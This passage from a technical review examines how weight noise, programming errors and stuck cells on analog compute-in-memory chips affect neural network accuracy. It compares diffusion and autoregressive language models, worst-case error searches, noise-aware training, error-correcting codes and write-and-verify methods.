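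Studies vary widely in how much of a model they run in analog memory. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) simulates the training of small adapters on analog arrays, with only attention projections in analog memory. For Llama-3-8B, these projections come from the first six of the model's 32 blocks. They hold about 3% of its weights, calculated from the model's dimensions, so nearly all the data movement would remain.

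### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models start with a sequence of masked positions and predict all the masked tokens in each round. They fill in the tokens with the highest confidence and leave the others masked until a later round, when more of the surrounding text is known. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generating text in this order makes the models more tolerant of noise.

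The proposed explanation is that a diffusion model can delay committing to a word. Suppose noise makes "wine" slightly more likely than "water" at some position. An autoregressive model has to choose immediately, and the rest of the text then follows from "wine". A diffusion model can leave the position open until other words make "water" the clear choice.

#### Tests of the explanation

The group simulated noise proportional to each weight's size and kept the errors the same throughout a text. At 10% noise, two autoregressive models of 7 and 8 billion weights had lost their lead over two diffusion models of similar size. At 30%, the diffusion models were ahead on all eight tests, by 20 points on ARC-Challenge (a set of science questions) and by 45 on GSM8K.

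Differences in training could have caused this, so the group also compared small models of both types with matched size and training. Noise again did less damage to the diffusion model. To test whether diffusion models benefit from averaging noise over many rounds, the group then drew new errors in each round. New errors gave no consistent advantage over fixed ones, which rules out averaging as the main explanation.

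To test the timing directly, the researchers forced a model with 45 million weights to fill in a position at a chosen round, keeping the prompt, the errors and the number of rounds the same. Forcing the choice in round 0 led to a mismatch rate of 83.5% in the text that followed, compared with 26.5% for round 8. A model with 125 million weights gave similar results. An early choice would probably hurt a noise-free model too, since little context is available at that point, and the researchers don't claim that timing is the only cause.

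They also found that showing the model more of the correct text increased the correct token's lead over its strongest competitor by much more than noise reduced it. Text the model had written itself increased the lead at least as much, while random text nearly eliminated it.

But delayed commitment can't explain all of the results. In the comparison of matched models, the group measured how well the models predicted existing text, a test in which neither model commits to its own tokens. The weights or training of diffusion models may therefore also make their individual predictions more robust. Their lead on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, also suggests this.

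#### Measurements on flash chips

The group also ran models on 16 analog chips with flash memory. The chips multiplied by the weights of the attention and fully connected layers, and digital hardware did everything else. The reported noise level was 15%. The table gives the loss for the small models (the average of −ln p over the predicted tokens, so lower is better) and accuracy on GSM8K for the large ones.

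| Model | Digital | With analog chips | Noise level for a 2% decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 45 million weights | 3.412 | 3.451 | 19% |
| Diffusion, 45 million weights | 3.465 | 3.494 | 27% |
| Autoregressive, 125 million weights | 3.183 | 3.207 | 28% |
| Diffusion, 125 million weights | 3.236 | 3.242 | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B (autoregressive) | 74.8% | 51.2% | 3% |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 70.2% | 62.8% | 9% |

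The group's claim that diffusion models tolerate 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise comes from the thresholds in the last column, which the group calls provisional. The thresholds range from 3% to 58%, while the chips ran at 15%, so the thresholds probably depend on the noise model as well as on the measurements. The accuracies of Llama and LLaDA are more direct evidence. LLaDA was less accurate than Llama on digital hardware but 11.6 points more accurate with the analog chips.

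LLaDA's advantage depends on how many rounds it runs. The results above are for 256 rounds.

| Rounds | Digital accuracy | With analog chips | Time per answer | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.73 s | 0.41 J |
| 128 | 64.2% | 50.3% | 1.42 s | 0.80 J |
| 256 | 70.2% | 62.8% | 2.81 s | 1.59 J |
| 512 | 74.1% | 71.2% | 5.58 s | 3.15 J |

With 128 rounds, LLaDA is no more accurate than Llama on the same chips. Doubling the rounds to 256 makes it much more accurate than Llama but doubles its time and energy. Feng and colleagues give no time or energy for Llama, so their results don't show which model would be more accurate for the same energy. Neither model was trained with noise, and retraining Llama with noise might narrow the gap without adding any computation during inference.

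## The worst chip rather than the average chip

Most accuracy figures for noisy networks are averages over many simulated chips, each with its own random draw of the errors. But a buyer gets a single chip, and an unlucky set of programming errors lowers its accuracy until someone rewrites the cells. These errors stay fixed, so they don't average out over thousands of inputs as fast read noise partly does.

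The table compares three hypothetical designs, with 1,000 chips of each. The 1st percentile is the accuracy that all but the worst 1% of chips reach.

| Accuracy of the 1,000 chips | Mean | Standard deviation | 1st percentile | Worst chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at 89%, 500 at 91% | 90% | 1.0 points | 89% | 89% |
| 950 at 92%, 50 at 52% | 90% | 8.7 points | 52% | 52% |
| 999 at 90.08%, 1 at 10% | 90% | 2.5 points | 90.08% | 10% |

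All three designs have the same mean, but one in 20 buyers of the second design gets a chip that is wrong about half the time. The standard deviation gives some sign of this problem but doesn't show how bad those chips are. The 1st percentile does, but it doesn't reflect the single failure in the third design.

Published error margins can make chips look more alike than they are. In their preprint, Rasch and colleagues report that DenseNet-121 had an error of 59.81% a year after direct mapping, with a standard error of 0.71 points over 24 simulated chips. The standard error describes the uncertainty of the mean. Multiplying it by the square root of 24 gives the standard deviation between chips, about 3.5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the worst 1% of chips would be wrong about 68% of the time or more.

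### How many draws a rare failure needs

If a share p of all chips fails, the probability of seeing at least one failure in n random draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the number of draws n has to be about 3/p, where p is the fraction of chips that fail. That means 300 draws if one chip in 100 fails, and 3 million if one in a million does. Seeing no failures in 24 draws rules out only failure rates above about 12%, with 95% confidence.

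Measuring the failure rate takes more draws than seeing one failure does. With n draws and a failure rate of p, the relative uncertainty is about 1/√(np), so an uncertainty of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 1%, that takes about 10,000 draws.

### A search for the worst combination

Random draws are a poor way to find the worst possible chip, because thousands of errors must combine to produce it. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, searched for that chip directly.

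They assume that a circuit rewrites each cell until its error is within a tolerance, which keeps every weight within ±0.03 of its target. They don't state what 0.03 is a fraction of, and they give the tolerance of a cell as both 0.1 and 0.06. Each cell stores one of four levels, from 0 to 3, and several cells make up a weight. An error of 0.1 in every cell changes the weight by 0.1/3, or 3.3%, of its maximum, so the bound is probably about 3% of the largest weight. This limit is strict for phase-change memory. With the 3.8% standard deviation that Joshi and colleagues measured, about 43% of cells would fall outside it.

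The number of correct answers changes in jumps, so an algorithm cannot follow its slope downhill. The search therefore uses the scores behind the answers:

1. It measures how far the correct class leads its strongest competitor on each image, counting zero if the network already gets the image wrong. (The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, which would reward correct answers.)
2. It calculates how each weight's error affects the total lead, and changes all the errors to reduce it.
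3. It repeats this with a penalty on the largest error, and adjusts the strength of the penalty until the errors just stay within ±0.03.

The table compares the result with the least accurate of 100,000 randomly drawn chips.

| Network and task | No errors | Worst of 100,000 random draws | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 99.12% | 97.34% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 4.27% |
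| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.06% |

For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the search took two days of computing, while the random draws took 160 days. An earlier method, designed to attack a network's weights, reduced the accuracy of most of the networks only to the level of guessing. To push accuracy below that level, the errors must steer the network away from the right answer.

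The damaged LeNet classified about half of the real 1s as 2s and most of the other digits as 1s. Its average confidence was 90% when it was wrong and 47% when it was right, so a system that rejects uncertain answers would have kept the wrong ones. About 65% of its weights had either no error or the largest error allowed.

Yan and colleagues conclude that deeper networks are more vulnerable, but the worst-case accuracies found by their search are all so close to zero that they hardly support a ranking. In the random draws, the deeper ResNet-18 lost 6 points on CIFAR-10 and the shallower ConvNet lost 25, although ConvNet also had less precise weights (4 bits instead of 8).

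The search isn't guaranteed to find the worst combination either. Yan, Hu and Shi (2023) tried a simpler search in *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, an extended version of the study. This search, which moves every weight by a fixed step in the harmful direction, took about half the time and reduced ConvNet's accuracy to 1.51%, compared with 4.27% for the original search.

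### Methods that raise the average

The three researchers then tested whether training could protect a network from the worst case. They compared ordinary noise training with adversarial training, which searches for the most harmful errors at each step and trains the network with them. The table gives the worst-case accuracy with errors of up to ±0.03. It lists two values for noise training on three networks because the 2022 paper and the extended version report different results.

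| Network and task | Ordinary training | Noise training (2022 / 2023) | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 7.35% | 18.58% / 81.58% | 98.26% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.27% | 63.71% / 3.71% | 67.09% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.00% | 32.84% / 2.84% | 34.84% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.00% | 3.57% / 3.57% | 7.41% |

The conflicting values share most of their digits, which suggests copying mistakes, but it isn't clear which version is right. The worst-case benefit of noise training is therefore uncertain for the first three networks. The results for adversarial training don't conflict, and they show that it rescued only the simplest network.

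Tighter limits on the errors also help. To keep worst-case accuracy within about 5 points of the original, ordinarily trained networks needed a bound of 0.009 for LeNet, 0.005 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 for ConvNet. Adversarial training relaxed the bound to 0.008 for ResNet-18 and 0.005 for ConvNet. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18's worst-case accuracy stayed below 20% even with a bound of 0.001. If these bounds are fractions of the largest weight, phase-change memory cannot meet them however often a circuit rewrites it, because in the model of Rasch and colleagues, slow read noise alone moves a half-conducting cell by about 3% of the maximum conductance within 25 seconds.

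### Could it happen by chance?

The worst case may be too unlikely to matter. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and consider it safe to ignore under natural conditions. The 2022 study they cite for this figure doesn't contain it, but a rough calculation supports it.

Suppose the harmful pattern specifies the direction of the error in each of 100,000 weights, roughly the number in a small LeNet. If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, about 50,000 will match the pattern, with a standard deviation of 158. The probability that a chip has at least 55,000 matches, nearly 32 standard deviations above the mean, is less than 10⁻²⁰⁰. Even with 55,000 matches, the matching errors would outnumber the others by only 10,000, a tenth of the total.

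This calculation assumes the errors are independent, as the 2022 study does. Manufacturing defects, heat and drift can affect many cells in the same way, so their combined effect needs separate tests. The calculation also doesn't apply to an attacker who can choose which cells to change.

The random draws are more relevant to ordinary buyers, and their results are worrying for some networks. The worst of 100,000 randomly simulated chips lost 40 points on Tiny ImageNet. In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, members of the same group (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also treat the extreme case as a poor engineering target. They write that such combinations may be "exceedingly rare" and recommend the 1st percentile as a more practical measure.

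### Training for the worst one percent

Yan, Qin and colleagues estimate the 1st percentile of accuracy by simulating 10,000 chips and taking the 100th-lowest accuracy. This estimate has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.9 percentage points.

The training method TRICE changes noise training in two ways. It reduces any random error above a set limit to that limit, but leaves negative errors uncapped. It also adjusts the noise level during training. Three copies of the network train at different noise levels, and after each pass through the data, all three continue from the copy with the best 1st percentile.

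The table gives the 1st percentile for LeNet on digits. The noise levels are standard deviations relative to the largest weight, converted from single-cell errors with the paper's formula. *CorrectNet* (2022) is an earlier method that limits how much a network can amplify errors.

| Noise level | Ordinary training | CorrectNet | Gaussian noise training | TRICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 70.7% | 90.7% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
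| 5.5% | 19.8% | 39.5% | 66.0% | 77.8% |
| 8.2% | 8.6% | 14.3% | 23.1% | 38.5% |

Ordinary noise training protects the worst 1% of chips well at the lowest of these noise levels. TRICE helps most when the noise is strong, although one chip in 100 is still too inaccurate to use at those levels. On CIFAR-10, it raised the 1st-percentile accuracy of the larger networks VGG-8 and ResNet-18 by up to 25 and 26 points, respectively, over Gaussian noise training.

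The explanation for these gains is less convincing than the gains themselves. The group argues that a network has a better 1st percentile if its loss, the error that training minimizes, has a steeper slope with respect to each weight. Capped noise should produce such a slope because its average is not zero. But the derivation approximates the bell curve in a way that fails in the tails, which determine the 1st percentile. For example, suppose an error z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If it raises the loss by z²/2, the increase exceeds 3.3 in the worst 1% of cases. If it instead changes the loss by z + z²/2, which has a slope of 1 at z = 0, that threshold rises to 5.0, so the slope makes the bad cases worse.

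The group's cap of two standard deviations also shifts the mean of the noise by less than 1% of a standard deviation. Tuning the noise level probably matters more. At the highest noise level in the table, capped noise with hand-picked settings reached 28.6%, which is 5.5 points more than Gaussian noise, and automatic tuning added another 10 points.

To improve accuracy in the absolute worst case, the extended study combined capped noise with adversarial training. At the lowest noise level tested, the combination raised ConvNet's worst-case accuracy from 12.2% to 56.1%, compared with 34.2% for TRICE alone. It reduced accuracy without noise by less than 2 points. With errors of up to ±0.03, worst-case accuracy stayed very low for some networks.

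Averages remain common even within this group. *Sustainable Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Non-Volatile Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2024), by Qin, Yan and colleagues, reports the mean of 200 simulated chips for a later training method. A sample of 200 is enough to estimate a mean, but only about two of those chips fall in the worst 1%.

### Stuck cells

A single stuck cell can matter on its own. Take a crossbar output with 512 inputs of equal strength, whose weights each use a cell at half the maximum conductance. With a programming error of 0.95 microsiemens per cell, the errors typically add up to about 21 microsiemens (0.95 × √512). One cell that should hold 0 but sticks at the maximum of 25 microsiemens adds about as much error as all the others together.

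A very small fraction of cells stuck at the maximum is enough to affect many outputs. A 512 by 512 array of weights with two cells per weight has 524,288 cells. If 0.02% of them, or about 105, stick at the maximum, nearly one output in five has at least one stuck cell.

A cell stuck at zero does less harm, since it only removes a weight. This may help explain why ResNet-32 lost only 0.12 points in the phase-change memory experiment, even though programming had failed on 0.9% of the cells meant to conduct. The network may also have tolerated the faults well, so the result doesn't show what failure rate would be safe for other networks.

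If a circuit detects a stuck cell, it can sometimes compensate with the other cell of the pair. Suppose the positive cell is stuck at 25 microsiemens and the weight needs to be 5. Setting the negative cell to 20 gives the right difference. A weight of −5 would need the negative cell at 30, which is out of range. Generic noise training does not use information about which cells are stuck or at what values.

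### Why digital error correction doesn't carry over

Digital memory can remove errors completely because a bit has only two valid values. A simple code stores each bit three times. If 111 turns into 110, a majority vote restores the original bit. More efficient codes use fewer extra bits, but they also correct errors by replacing the stored pattern with the nearest valid one.

An analog weight can take any value in its range, so an error can't be corrected by rounding to the nearest valid value. A reading of 0.33 could be a correct 0.33 or a disturbed 0.34. Digital error-correcting codes also assume that most bits are correct, but nearly every analog cell is slightly wrong. A crossbar never reads its weights separately during inference, so a decoder would have to work on the weighted sums it outputs.

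Giving each cell only four levels doesn't solve this. The levels would be 8.3 microsiemens apart, and rounding can remove an error only if it is less than half of that. When a sum includes 512 cells, its error is typically 21 microsiemens, which is far too large. Reading only a few rows at a time would make rounding possible, but would lose most of the crossbar's speed.

Analog codes check the sums instead. Suppose three columns should give 2, 3 and 5. An extra column holds the sum of their weights, so it gives 10. A second extra column holds the first column's weights plus twice the second's and three times the third's, so it gives 2 + 6 + 15 = 23. If the middle column wrongly gives 7, the plain sum of the three outputs is 4 too high and the weighted sum is 8 too high. Dividing 8 by 4 gives 2, which identifies the second column, and subtracting 4 from its output corrects it.

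In practice, small errors in every column make the check less sensitive. If each of 16 columns has an error of size e, their sum typically has an error of about 4e. The check column has to hold weights about four times as large as the others. To fit them into the conductance range, the chip must store a quarter of each weight and multiply the result by four, which also raises the column's own error to about 4e. The two sides of the comparison then typically differ by 5.7e even if nothing has failed. The stuck cell in the example above adds only about e, so it would go unnoticed. Such a code can catch a broken converter or wire, but not the ordinary errors that lower accuracy. Two check columns for every 16 also add 12.5% to the array.

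### Verified rewriting and its cost

Write-and-verify, which repeatedly writes and reads each cell, reduces errors when weights are stored, but the circuit has to work cell by cell. In *SWIM*, Yan, Hu and Shi (2022) give an average of ten write cycles per weight and cite an estimate that programming a single ResNet-18 with 11 million weights takes more than a week.

They save time by verifying only the weights that matter most. In a trained network, the loss is near a minimum, so an error Δw in one weight raises it by about

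½ h (Δw)²

where h is the second derivative, a measure of how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes. One pass through the network and back gives h for every weight. In LeNet, h had a correlation of 0.83 with the accuracy lost when that weight was disturbed, while the size of the weight predicted almost nothing.

The table gives LeNet's accuracy at the highest noise level tested, over 3,000 simulated chips. The last column assumes a bell curve.

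| Cells verified | Share of write cycles | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Estimated 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.46% | 2.16 points | 89.4% |
| Random choice | 10% | 94.89% | 1.90 points | 90.5% |
| Largest weights | 10% | 96.20% | 1.11 points | 93.6% |
| Most sensitive weights | 10% | 98.12% | 0.16 points | 97.7% |
| All | 100% | 98.58% | 0.08 points | 98.4% |

Verifying the most sensitive weights raises mean accuracy by less than 4 points, but raises the estimated 1st percentile by more than 8. The method worked less well on Tiny ImageNet, a harder task, where using a tenth of the write cycles left ResNet-18 up to 3 points less accurate than full verification.

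*Write or not* (2022) reduces the effort differently, with a probabilistic rule for when to stop rewriting a cell. Neither approach protects against changes after the last check, such as drift. Data that a chip writes during inference needs checking too. In the attention cache of Feng and colleagues, the chip keeps its digital copy of a token's key and value until it has verified the analog copy, so a failed write doesn't lose the data.

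### Tuning and testing each chip

Training on the chip can compensate for errors that remain after rewriting. In the simulations for *SWIM*, this training restored full software accuracy, but needed 32 times as many write cycles as complete verification for LeNet and 155 times as many for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. The chip also needs extra circuits to calculate the weight changes. Wan and colleagues' layer-by-layer retraining avoids the rewriting, but still requires a separate training run for every chip.

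Testing each chip takes much less work, and Yan, Hu and Shi recommend it for safety-critical uses in place of sampling a few chips from a batch. For a chip that is about 90% accurate, about 3,500 test images are enough to measure its accuracy to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence. A manufacturer can then rewrite the chips that fail, and they may pass the next test because each rewrite produces new programming errors. If 1% of chips fail and the errors are independent each time, one in 10,000 would fail twice. Rewriting doesn't repair stuck cells, though, and a chip that passes at the factory can lose accuracy as it ages, so it would need further tests in use.
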